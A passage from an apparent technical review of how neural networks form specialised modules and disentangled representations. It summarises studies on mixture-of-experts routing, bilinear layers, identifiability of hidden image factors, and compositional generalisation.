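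In all four generators, the families with more readable elements also had higher success rates. The researchers avoided layers with direct access to the prompt text, where the elements would be easy to read whether or not the picture was right.

In three of the generators, the classifiers used activations from near the end of the network, including the last steps of drawing the picture. If a generator leaves the crown off the bear, activations that describe the nearly finished picture may lack a crown because the picture does. Hard prompts, such as those asking for exactly 17 tomatoes, could also lower both measures at once. A better test of whether poor internal representations cause the failures would be to change the activations to restore a missing element and check whether it then appears in the picture.

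## Whether built-in modules specialise, and what they save

Redhardt and colleagues' networks handled new combinations without built-in modules. How much modules help a student depends on whether each one comes to match one part of the task, and on how much the student gains if it does. These are separate questions, though researchers often treat them as one. A network can have separate modules that each handle a bit of every part of the task, and it can also have well-specialised modules that don't make it more accurate.

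### Modules that learn their own rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested modular networks on synthetic tasks with known rules. In the simplest tasks, the input is two random numbers and a label c that names one of R rules. Each rule is a different weighted sum:

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

Each modular network had one module per rule, and its output was a weighted average of the modules' outputs. The researchers compared four designs:

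- **Monolithic:** one large network receives the numbers and the label.
- **Modular:** every module receives the numbers and the label, and produces a confidence score that sets its weight in the average.
- **Rule-only routing:** the weights depend on the label alone.
- **Ground truth:** the researchers assign one module to each rule.

With enough capacity, each of the first three designs can compute anything the ground-truth design can, so if they do worse, the problem is in training.

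A network suffers from collapse when it leaves some of its modules unused. The researchers' measures of collapse include 1 − R × p, where R is the number of rules and p is how often the network uses its least active module. One of their measures of specialisation is how much information the choice of module gives about the rule, rescaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. Suppose four modules learn four equally common rules, but one module handles two rules and another never activates. Collapse is then 1, the maximum, while the specialisation score is a fairly good 0.25. A network that chose its modules at random would have no collapse but the worst possible specialisation score.

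Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on 2 to 32 rules. The ground-truth networks did best in most comparisons, while the ordinary modular networks usually beat the monolithic ones by only a small margin. With few rules, the monolithic networks did about as well as the others or sometimes better. Collapse and poor specialisation both worsened as the number of rules grew, and rule-only routing helped only a little.

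This may be partly because every module received the rule's label, so a single module could learn several rules and still give correct answers. The researchers also used generic training settings, and tuning them might have narrowed the gap.

### Why a shared layer mixes two solutions

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) explains mathematically why specialisation is hard. In one of its tasks, eight objects differ in three features (size, shape and colour), and each feature is recorded as +1 or −1. The input also includes an index with one unit for each object. Some outputs are left or right turns that depend on the object's features, and others are memorised behaviours unique to each object. A network can compute the turns from either the features or the index, but only using the features works for new objects.

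The researchers solved the training dynamics of linear networks with one hidden layer. These networks learn in modes, each linking a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs. In the training data, large objects share a value on the size unit, but they also have their own index units and memorised behaviours. A single mode includes all of these, so the network can't strengthen the link from size to turns without also strengthening the other links in that mode.

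A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a linear network trains on N objects whose features are uncorrelated, starting from tiny weights. For each turn, the features supply this share of the output, and the index supplies the rest:

N / (N + 1)

With four training objects, the share is 0.8. A new object's index unit has no learned weight, so the network outputs 0.8 instead of 1. With 1,000 objects, it would output 0.999. Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network never learns a fully systematic mapping in these tasks, but they define any contribution from the index as a failure, so their result is compatible with Redhardt and colleagues' success with many training tasks.

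Giving the turns and the memorised behaviours separate hidden layers solves only part of the problem, because the index can still influence the turns. The module for turns becomes fully systematic only if it receives only the features and produces only the turns. It then needs far less data, because any three objects with linearly independent features determine the whole mapping, whereas the full task requires all eight. Three randomly chosen objects are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time.

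The researchers found a similar effect in a nonlinear network that read three handwritten digits side by side. It had to identify each digit and assign the whole number to one of 1,000 classes. With shared layers, learning the whole-number classes interfered with learning the digits. When each kind of output had its own parallel set of layers, the network identified the digits with almost no error on both training and test images. The researchers chose this division themselves, so the experiment shows that the right division helps but not how to find it.

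### Scarcity and competition

Béna and Goodman, whose sparsely connected blocks specialised only weakly, also looked for conditions that make modules specialise without a perfect division. Their network had to report one of two digits, depending on whether the two had the same parity. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit.

Specialisation increased when connections or neurons were scarce. When both modules received both digits, the size of the modules mattered most, and they divided the work once neither was large enough to recognise both digits. This fits Schug and colleagues' finding that a lot of spare capacity can make a teacher's modules harder to recover. Correlation between the digits prevented specialisation, because knowing one digit gave information about the other.

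Specialisation also changed while the network processed an input. It fell sharply as soon as well-connected modules exchanged information, so measuring it only at the end could miss earlier specialisation.

Other constraints can have a similar effect. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) used gates to control which weights were active, and made the gates non-negative, bounded and faster to learn than the weights. The weights then formed modules for different tasks. The fast gates protected what the weights had already learned, and the specialised weights made the gates adapt faster. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, networks that had to remember two independent things still developed units with mixed roles unless a penalty reduced the information shared between two groups of units.

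Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to a few modules called experts. Designers often add a load-balancing penalty to prevent collapse, but random routing is also balanced, so balance doesn't guarantee specialisation. *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining* (2025) notes that load balancing can even hinder specialisation. However, *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) cites an analysis of the language model OLMoE that found strong specialisation among its experts.

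Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, replaced the router with direct competition between groups of neurons in a hidden layer. For each image, they kept the group with the strongest response and set the others to zero. One penalty encouraged a clear winner for each image, and another encouraged even use of the groups across many images. Neither penalty used the image's class.

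With four groups, the network classified 57.8% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The choice of group carried 0.65 nats of information about the class, out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.04 in the ordinary network. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. With 16 groups, accuracy was 56.8% with competition and 51.0% with a learned router.

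Rossigneux and Haroun also deleted each group in turn. In the earlier of two layers, this reduced accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on the classes that mainly used the group and by 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0 points. The gap in an ordinary network was almost as large, at 10.6 points. In the later layer, the gap was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. The evidence that the groups do separate jobs is therefore much stronger for the later layer, though even there specialisation made little difference to accuracy.

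Photographs have no known set of hidden parts, so the experiment can't test whether the groups match the true parts. In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) studied a teacher whose parts are known. Its inputs fall into clusters, and each cluster has its own function. All clusters also share a function whose contributions cancel out across the whole dataset.

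An undivided network provably fails to detect the clusters, while a mixture of experts succeeds. Early in training, different experts make slightly more progress on different clusters, and the router learns to send each input to an expert that has made more progress on its cluster. The proof relies on training in stages, with the experts restarting from random weights after the router has learned. It also assumes that the clusters differ in their average inputs, so that the router can tell them apart. Under these conditions, a student can find the boundaries between a teacher's parts without labels for them.

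### Layers that multiply

A network's basic operations can also favour separation, even if nobody divides it into modules. While a ReLU unit uses one weighted sum of its inputs, a unit in a bilinear layer computes two and multiplies them:

g(x) = (w · x)(v · x)

Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, argue that this helps a network keep the parts of a multiplicative task apart. They describe the layer by a matrix of the strengths with which pairs of inputs interact, and split the target's matrix into orthogonal modes. If cᵢ is the learned strength of mode i and sᵢ is its correct strength, gradient descent in small steps gives

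dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the layer's two sets of weights already represent that mode. No other mode appears in the equation, so the network can learn or remove one without affecting the rest. However, the derivation assumes that the learned modes already line up with the target's. It therefore shows that aligned modes stay separate, while the alignment itself depends on starting from small weights.

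The researchers tested this on a target with two parts that share an input:

y = x₁ᵀAx₂ + x₂ᵀBx₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are groups of inputs, and A and B are fixed matrices. In the bilinear network, every active unit served only one of the two parts, and many units were inactive. In the ReLU network, most units responded to all three groups. Pruning the bilinear network could remove almost all of the first part while keeping over 90% of the performance on the second. In the ReLU network, removing one part also damaged the other.

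The multiplication doesn't force this separation. If each group were a single number and both matrices were 1, the target would be x₂(x₁ + x₃), and one bilinear unit could compute both parts. The prior probably works best when the parts use their shared input in different ways.

Recovery was also incomplete in addition modulo 97. The correct operation gives equal weight to 97 frequencies. By the researchers' measure, the bilinear network spread its weight over the equivalent of about 33 equally weighted frequencies, and the ReLU network over fewer than eight.

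The bilinear network generalised better than ReLU networks to repeated operations. After learning to move one step around a cycle of 400 numbers, it could predict the result of about 80 steps in a row, while the ReLU networks failed before ten. These tasks all have the algebraic structure that bilinear layers suit, and Nema and colleagues caution that the benefits may not extend to ordinary perception.

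### How many examples modules can save

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy et al., 2025) studies how much training data a network saves when its modules match the task. If a function of m inputs can vary freely everywhere, dividing each input's range into ten intervals gives 10^m cells to learn about, or a billion for nine inputs. If the function is instead a sum of nine functions of one number each, there are only 90 intervals.

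The theory treats a network as a linear function of its adjustable parameters. In this model, p parameters leave the following share of the target's variation uncovered:

(p + 1)^(−Ω^(−m))

The constant Ω describes how quickly the target becomes more complex as inputs are added. With 1,000 parameters and the researchers' fitted Ω of 1.57, the uncovered share is about 6% for two inputs and 89% for nine.

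For a modular network, the target must be a sum of functions that each depend on only b numbers, each a weighted sum of the inputs, and the student must have the same form. The exponent then contains b instead of m, so with b = 1 the uncovered share is about 1% for any number of inputs. When training examples outnumber parameters, the number of examples needed for a given error no longer depends on m.

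This argument understates how hard it is to find the right weighted sums, which define the boundaries between modules. In the linear model, finding them is an ordinary regression problem, but in a real network gradient descent can easily get stuck. On sine waves, randomly initialised modules did worse than a monolithic network.

#### Finding the boundaries first

Boopathy and colleagues therefore find promising weighted sums before they train the whole network. For a candidate set of weights û, they compute a table K of similarities between training inputs, in which two inputs are similar if they have similar weighted sums. They then adjust û to reduce

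yᵀK⁻¹y

where y is the list of target outputs. This quantity measures how large a model's weights must be to fit the data using those similarities. It is large when inputs that look similar have very different outputs.

For example, suppose two inputs have outputs of 1 and −1. The quantity is 200 if û gives them a similarity of 0.99, but 2 if the similarity is 0. The procedure would therefore favour weights that make the two inputs less similar. The researchers repeat the search from different random starting points to initialise all the modules, then train the whole network normally.

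On the sine-wave task, the resulting weights clustered closely around the true ones before any ordinary training. This is direct evidence that the student can recover hidden structure from a target's outputs. The aligned networks also needed fewer examples than either alternative for tasks with two to nine inputs. They still needed more examples as the number of inputs grew, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of training.

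The target error of 1.5 was also lenient. If each function contains three sine waves, as in the paper's illustration, always predicting zero would give an average squared error of 1.5. The comparison may therefore measure how well the networks avoid very bad predictions more than how accurately they learn the function.

The researchers also tested modules that use the distance from a point instead of a weighted sum, with five inputs and 1,000 training examples. In another task, Compositional CIFAR-10, the network classifies several small photographs joined into one long input. The table gives results for six photographs at a time, after training on a million such inputs.

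| Test | Monolithic | Modules, random start | Modules, aligned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves of distances (error) | 1.30 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Six photographs (accuracy) | 42.9% | 45.7% | 50.5% |
| New combinations of classes (accuracy) | 42.6% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| Strong noise in training images (accuracy) | 31.8% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

New combinations of classes hardly reduced any network's accuracy, so most of the modular networks' advantage came from classifying individual photographs better. With strong noise, alignment no longer helped.

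#### Having modules or knowing the boundaries

On the six photographs, about a third of the total gain comes from having modules and the rest from alignment. The modules share one set of weights, so each photograph helps to train the same classifier. Some of the gain from having modules could come from this sharing rather than from the division into modules.

For the sine waves, by contrast, modules alone hurt performance in the original version, so the whole gain depended on alignment. In the version with distances, modules alone produced about four fifths of the improvement, and the further gain from alignment was within the margin of error. How much alignment helps probably depends on how easily gradient descent can find the boundaries by itself.

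Mittal and colleagues had to specify which module their ground-truth networks should use, but Boopathy and colleagues' method finds the module boundaries from the student's training inputs and outputs. On high-dimensional sine-wave tasks, it did almost as well as giving the student the true weighted sums, and on low-dimensional ones it did better. The outputs therefore contained enough information to locate the boundaries, though ordinary training often failed to use it. The researchers still had to supply the general form of the target and a similarity measure suited to each task, which would be harder to choose for an unfamiliar teacher.

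## Recovering hidden factors from images

In this section, the teacher generates images from hidden factors, such as an object's shape, position and colour, and the student may receive only the images. The student has to recover the factors, which are the teacher's inputs, whereas most students in the earlier sections received at least some of those inputs.

Researchers usually test whether a student can recover hidden factors on rendered images whose factors are known. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) describes two standard datasets. Shapes3D shows an object in a simple room and has six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Every combination appears once, which makes 480,000 images. Cars3D has 17,568 images of 183 cars, seen from 4 heights and 24 directions. The student trains without factor labels, and researchers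 use the labels only to score it.

The student is usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder with a penalty that pushes the numbers in its bottleneck, called the code, towards independent bell-curve distributions. The encoder produces the code from an image, and the decoder redraws the image from the code.

### Why images alone are not enough

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled code from images alone. For any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, infinitely many codes have the same distribution as the factors but mix them so that changing any one factor changes every number in the code.

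The proof builds such a code in three steps. Suppose that colour and size each vary evenly between 0 and 1.

1. Convert each factor to the matching point on a standard bell curve. A colour of 0.9 becomes 1.28, and a size of 0.5 becomes 0.
2. Rotate the pair, for example by 45 degrees, which gives 0.91 and 0.91.
3. Convert both numbers back to the range from 0 to 1, which gives 0.82 and 0.82.

If the colour changes to 0.1 and the size stays the same, both numbers in the code change to 0.18. But the new numbers are still independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, because two independent bell-curve variables form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. A decoder that reverses the three steps and then draws the picture will produce the same images with the same frequencies.

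This is a nonlinear version of the rotated hidden layer in the first section. Images alone don't determine which of the two codes the teacher used, and if the student's code is disentangled with respect to one, it is entangled with respect to the other. A VAE's penalty doesn't help, because the entangled numbers are just as independent as the original factors. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the student needs a prior that selects one kind of solution, and that the data must come from a process that fits this prior.

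The theorem applies to arbitrary image generators, so assumptions about the generator can restore identifiability even without extra data. *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (2026) proves identifiability when each factor's distribution has a sharp peak and the generator and its inverse are analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The construction above isn't a counterexample, because converting a sharply peaked distribution to a bell curve is not analytic at the peak. The guarantee fails if the factors already follow bell curves, because a rotation can then mix them smoothly.

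*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) instead assumes that different factors change the image in directions at right angles to each other. In Shapes3D, for instance, the floor colour and the wall colour affect different pixels. The paper suggests that this helps explain why VAEs often succeed on synthetic images. The assumption is less plausible for an object's size and distance from the camera, since shrinking an object changes the image in almost the same way as moving it away.

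### A study of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well the leading methods of the time worked in practice. They compared six kinds of VAE, each with a different penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, on seven image datasets. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six strengths for each penalty and 50 random seeds for each setting.

No method was consistently best. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, so a lucky seed was often enough for a model with poor settings to outscore one with good settings.

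Researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without factor labels. Neither reconstruction error nor the other scores available during training consistently identified them. Models using settings chosen with labels on one dataset did no worse than a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time when the dataset and metric stayed the same and only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when both the dataset and the metric changed.

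The study also found no reliable sign that disentangled codes let a classifier learn from fewer examples. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence against such a benefit, because the models had not reliably disentangled the factors.

These methods are old, but some of the difficulties remain. One is that the metrics measure different things, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that they don't always agree. The DCI disentanglement score is high when each number in the code is informative about only one factor, while the mutual information gap (MIG) is high when each factor is concentrated in one number. A code that spreads colour over three numbers and uses them for nothing else can therefore score high on DCI and low on MIG. This apparently happened in *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for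 Disentangled Representation Learning* (2026), where the student encodes factors in blocks and had the highest average DCI score on Shapes3D but a lower MIG than some competing methods.

A student's code may also have more slots than it needs. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026), increasing the number of slots in the code from 10 to 30 left the Shapes3D factors just as predictable but spread them over more slots.

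### Pairs of images that share factors

Two video frames taken close together usually differ in only a few factors. For example, a robot arm may have moved one joint while the lighting and the objects stayed the same. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) showed in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that a student can identify the factors from such pairs without being told which ones changed.

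In the entangled code for colour and size, both numbers change when only the colour changes. A student given the information that exactly one factor differs between the images can therefore rule out this code.

The theorem assumes unlimited pairs, a smooth and invertible image generator, and independent, continuous factors. The student must also know how many factors change in each pair. Finally, for every factor, there must be some chance that it is the only one kept fixed in both of two randomly drawn pairs. Any model that meets these assumptions and matches the data perfectly is then disentangled, apart from the order of the factors and a separate rescaling of each. If colour and size always changed together, the last condition would fail, and the student could mix the two and still match every pair.

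In practice, the number of changed factors is unknown, so the researchers estimate it for each pair. Their method computes how much each number in the encoder's code differs between the two images. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences, then replaces each number whose difference is below the threshold with its average over the two images. For example, if the differences are 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1, the threshold is 1.55, so the method treats the third number as changed and forces the other three to be the same for both images.

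Six thousand models trained on pairs of images from five collections had clearly better disentanglement scores than 9,000 models trained on single images. The paired models were selected by reconstruction error on the pairs, without factor labels, and were competitive even with single-image models selected using labels. The pairs therefore helped with selecting models as well as training them.

The evidence comes from artificial pairs, though, which the researchers built by taking an image's known factors and changing some of them. These pairs fit the method's assumptions much better than real video would. The method did better when fewer factors changed. If every factor changed, then unless all the numbers differed by the same amount, the method would still treat at least the one that differed least as shared and erase a real difference between the images.

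Telling the student which factor changed generally improved the results when only that factor changed, but it can also make the student less robust. When other factors changed as well, a method that relied on this information got worse, particularly on datasets with many factors.

The guarantee also depends on the information the student receives about each pair. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) distinguishes two cases. If the two images are known to have the same colour, the student can learn a code in which fixing the colour number fixes the colour. If they are known to differ only in colour, it can learn a code in which changing the colour number changes no other factor. Full disentanglement requires both properties.

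### Tasks that use only a few factors

Tasks that each depend on a few factors are another source of information. Judging whether a fruit is ripe may depend on its colour but not its position, while picking it up depends on its position and size. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that a student can use such tasks to separate the factors, which is the result Schug and colleagues cited.

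The student learns one encoder for all the tasks and a separate linear predictor for each. Each predictor has to use as few numbers from the encoder's code as possible. If a task depends only on colour, its predictor needs one weight with a disentangled code but two with a code rotated by 45 degrees. Requiring sparse predictors across many tasks therefore favours the disentangled code.

Unlike the results for independent factors, this one allows the factors to be correlated. It instead requires varied tasks: for every factor, the tasks that don't use it must collectively use all the others. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that without this condition the student would separate the factors only into groups, leaving some mixing within each group.

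The weights must also vary among tasks that use the same factors. Suppose there are three factors and only three tasks, with these weights:

| Task | Weights on the true factors | Weights on a mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 2 |
| B | 1, 0, 1 | 4, 2, 0 |
| C | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 4, 4 |

Each task needs two nonzero weights with either code, so the sparsity requirement can't distinguish the two codes. A fourth task with weights of 1, 2 and 0 on the true factors would need weights of 1, 1 and 5 on the mixed code. The sparsity requirement would then favor the true factors.

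The researchers tested the method on Shapes3D, with 50 examples per task and each factor having an even chance of being used. Even when the factors were strongly correlated, the method recovered them well and did much better than a rival method that assumes independence. The sparsity penalty worked only at certain strengths, and the researchers left open how to choose one. Performance on held-out examples can't be used to choose it, because disentangled and entangled codes may fit equally well.

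Lachapelle and colleagues also found the improvement in sample efficiency that was missing from the 12,000-model study. They simulated a task with 100 factors, only five of which mattered, and compared a disentangled code (the true factors) with an entangled one (the same factors, rotated). With a sparse predictor and 25 training examples, the disentangled code explained more than half of the variance in new cases, while the entangled code explained almost none. Performance reached its best level after 50 examples with the disentangled code and after 150 with the entangled code.

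The advantage of a disentangled code shrank as more factors became relevant to the task. As with the copying networks in the first section, it depended on penalising absolute weights, and it disappeared with a penalty on squared weights. A disentangled code therefore helps only when the task depends on few factors and the learner can exploit that sparsity.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) instead applies sparsity to the image generator, penalising the number of outputs each factor affects. This needs no task labels, but it suits factors like an object's colour better than factors like lighting, which may affect every pixel.

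### Non-negative units that save energy

Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing costs energy. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) works out when these two constraints cause a network to represent factors in separate units. In its basic model, a linear network must reconstruct the factors perfectly while keeping its hidden units non-negative and minimising the sum of squared activities and weights. ReLU units and weight decay impose similar constraints in ordinary networks.

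In a small example, two factors, s1 and s2, vary between −1 and 1 with a mean of zero. A separated code uses the units s1 + 1 and s2 + 1, where the added constant prevents negative values. A rotated code uses (s1 + s2)/√2 + b and (s1 − s2)/√2 + b, where b is the smallest constant that prevents negative values. The two codes have equally large weights, so only the activity matters. The table gives the average sum of squared activities for each code.

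| Values of (s1, s2) in the data | Separated code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| The four corners (±1, ±1), equally often | 4 | 6 |
| The same corners, with a correlation of 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
| (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), equally often | 3 | 2 |

When s1 and s2 can both be −1 at once, their sum can fall to −2, so the rotated code needs a large constant to stay non-negative. If this never happens, a smaller constant is enough and the rotated code uses less energy. The correlation makes no difference here because it changes how often each corner occurs but not which corners exist. The factors in the last row are uncorrelated, but mixing them still saves energy.

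Dorrell and colleagues prove that, for any finite dataset, the best code keeps the factors in separate units if and only if a particular ellipse lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. The factors' lowest values and their correlations determine this ellipse. In the first and third rows of the table, it is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square formed by the corners but not inside the diamond formed by the other four points. The factors' joint range must therefore be sufficiently spread out, but it need not include every combination. In one test close to the boundary, removing a single data point turned a separated code into a mixed one.

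The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. The researchers trained an autoencoder on realistic rendered images, restricting each number in its code to a few values and heavily penalising its weights. Removing the corners of the factors' joint range damaged disentanglement more than removing central data or adding correlations that preserved the range.

They also tested recurrent students of randomly initialised recurrent teachers. They chose inputs to control which combinations of hidden activity occurred in the teacher. The students stayed modular when the teacher's units were correlated but still reached their extreme values together. The students became mixed when those extreme combinations were missing, and more slowly when they were only rare.

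When the range condition fails, the energy prior favours a mixed code, however separate the factors are in the teacher. The exact result also assumes perfect reconstruction. If training allows small errors in exchange for lower energy, very rare combinations will have almost no effect on what the student learns, so a corner that occurs once in a million images may not help.

Researchers can also mistake a separated code for a mixed one if they don't know all the factors. In one simulation, each unit tracked one of three objects whose positions were correlated. When the researchers analysed only two of the objects, the units for the third appeared to respond to both.

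### Recombining codes

Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, train a student by mixing the codes of different images. Each code consists of several slots. If one slot holds the object's colour and another its shape, swapping the colour slots of two images should produce two new realistic images. If the slots are entangled, a swap may produce an image unlike any in the collection.

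The mixing rule depends on the kind of factor. An image has exactly one floor colour and one wall colour, so each slot of the new code must come from the same slot in one of the two originals. Objects are interchangeable, so the new code can combine any object slots from either image, as long as the total number stays the same. For scenes with both kinds of factor, the researchers reserve some slots for each and apply both rules.

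Two losses then score the recombined image. The first uses an image generator trained on the same collection to estimate how realistic the image is. This could reward the student for drawing any realistic image regardless of the code, so the second requires the encoder to recover the recombined code from the image. On Shapes3D, the DCI score was 0.175 with neither loss, 0.224 with realism alone, 0.597 with code recovery alone and 0.887 with both.

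The table compares DCI scores averaged over ten runs. FactorVAE was one of the six methods in the 12,000-model study. MPI3D contains images of a robot arm.

| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.161 | 0.611 | 0.240 |
| DisCo | 0.271 | 0.708 | 0.292 |
| DisDiff | 0.232 | 0.723 | 0.337 |
| Recombination | 0.365 | 0.837 | 0.458 |

DisDiff uses the same encoder and decoder design as recombination, so the architecture alone doesn't explain why recombination did better. On another metric, recombination also did best on Shapes3D and MPI3D but scored 0.877 on Cars3D, compared with 0.976 for DisDiff.

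The method could also separate an image's artistic style from the objects in it. After the researchers swapped the style slots of two images, a classifier recognised the intended style 96.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the best of three other methods. Those methods had no slot reserved for style, so the researchers had to search for the swap that worked best for each.

The results depend heavily on the mixing rule. When Jung and colleagues applied the mixing rule for objects to the Shapes3D dataset, the DCI score fell from 0.887 to 0.127. Users therefore have to know in advance what kind of factors the images contain, which the researchers list as a limitation.

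The method also assumes that every recombination the rule allows is a possible image. If a collection contained red cubes and blue spheres but no blue cubes, a student with separate slots for colour and shape would produce blue cubes, and the realism loss might penalise it even though its code is right. This resembles the range condition for energy-saving units, since both priors can favour mixing factors when combinations are missing.

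Even when all combinations exist, the impossibility theorem still applies to recombination. Recombination does rule out a plain rotation of evenly spread factors. Colour and size would fill a square and the rotated codes would fill a diamond, so combining coordinates from two points in the diamond can give a point outside it that matches no real image. But the entangled code in the theorem fills a square, just as the factors do. Any recombination of its numbers decodes to a realistic image, from which the encoder can recover the same numbers, so neither loss would favour the disentangled code. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical guarantee. Its high scores probably also depend on the networks and the optimiser, which may learn the disentangled code more easily than the theorem's more complicated alternatives.

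## Whether disentangled representations handle new combinations

We might expect a student that stores shape and position separately to draw a square where its training images showed only other shapes. Researchers can test this by leaving some combinations of factors out of the training images and checking whether the student can reproduce them.

### Removing combinations from the training images

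Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, ran such tests on Shapes3D and on dSprites, a collection of black-and-white pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, angle and position. They compared three kinds of exclusion:

- **One combination of all the factors:** for example, ellipses within one range of sizes and angles never appear in the bottom-right corner, but other ellipses do.
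- **Every combination of two values:** squares never appear in the right half of the picture, but other shapes do, and squares appear on the left.
- **Part of one factor's range:** nothing ever appears in the right half.

The last exclusion tests extrapolation rather than recombination, because the student has never seen any object on the right.

The students were VAEs with penalties of different kinds and strengths, and their codes ranged from entangled to fairly well disentangled. All passed the first test and failed the other two, and more disentangled students did no better. The first test is easy to pass without combining factors, because the training images include ellipses very similar to the missing ones. When the missing image was a square on the right, entangled students tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had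 seen there.

None of these codes was perfectly disentangled, so the researchers also trained a decoder directly on the true factors. Its error was lower, but it still failed to draw the missing combinations.

In another experiment, the student had to change one factor of an image to match a second image, for example by turning an ellipse into a square without moving it. This task encouraged disentanglement without a strong penalty. The table gives the disentanglement score, where 1 is best, and the reconstruction error (negative log-likelihood), where lower is better.

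| Excluded from training | Disentanglement | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all the factors | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Every combination of two values | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Part of one factor's range | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

### Encoder or decoder

A decoder can fail even with a perfect code, as the one trained on the true factors did. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) asked whether the encoder fails too. They used the image-changing task to train students with very high disentanglement scores, typically above 0.95. They then removed squares on the right from dSprites, blue or purple pill shapes from Shapes3D, and cylinders in the upper half of the vertical range from MPI3D.

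The students' encoders gave the missing combinations the wrong codes. In dSprites and Shapes3D, these codes shifted towards those of combinations seen in training. The shift was smaller in MPI3D, but the codes became more variable. An encoder trained on its own to predict the true factors made similar errors, as did one retrained on the reduced data to work with a frozen decoder trained on all the images. A code can therefore be almost perfectly disentangled on the training images and still mix the factors on images of new combinations.

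The students did succeed with some pairs of factors, such as floor and wall colour, correctly reproducing combinations left out of their training. Montero and colleagues call these pairs non-interactive. The two factors affect different pixels, so a student can learn each separately. In interactive pairs, such as shape and position, the factors jointly determine the same pixels, and the student also has to learn how they interact. This distinction, and the fact that some tests left out very few combinations, may explain some of the earlier reports of success.

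Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, examined extrapolation more broadly, training more than 2,000 models with 17 learning methods, some of which used factor labels. When one factor took values outside its training range, the models' predictions drifted towards the average value seen in training. But when the researchers used a code that kept the factors separate on the test images too, generalisation was almost perfect, with an R² of at least 0.99. For these prediction tasks, the main difficulty was obtaining such a code for unfamiliar images.

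### More varied data

These experiments used small networks and a few artificial datasets. Later work on larger vision models has shifted attention from whether a code separates the factors to how the network combines them. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, which found that more varied concepts helped more than extra data of the same kind, also examined whether a network's representations are linearly factored. In a linearly factored representation, the vector for an image is the sum of one vector for each concept:

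h(blue, circle) = h(blue) + h(circle)

The change from red to blue is then the same for every shape. If the network has vectors for a red square, a red circle and a blue square, the vector for a blue circle must be

h(blue, circle) = h(red, circle) + h(blue, square) − h(red, square)

The paper reports that this structure often emerges in training, though it isn't guaranteed. A representation can be linearly factored without being disentangled in the strict sense, because linear factoring doesn't require each concept to have its own units.

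Results on whether disentanglement helps models handle new combinations remain mixed. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites studies that found no necessary link between disentanglement and compositional generalisation, and others that found a benefit in specific settings.

### Three known cells and a missing fourth

Even a perfectly separated code leaves open how to combine its parts. Suppose a task assigns a number to each combination of colour and shape, and the student has seen three of the four:

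| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 3 |
| Blue | 4 | ? |

If the student adds a value for colour to a value for shape, changing a square to a circle always adds 2, so it predicts 4 + 2 = 6 for a blue circle. If the true rule multiplies the two values, the same change triples the number, and the correct answer is 12. Both rules fit the three known cells, and the code for a blue circle is the same in either case.

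Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, prove that a large class of kernel models behaves like the additive student. Kernel models transform the input in a fixed way and train only a final linear layer. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel models under some conditions. The theory assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, as it does when every colour and every shape has its own input unit.

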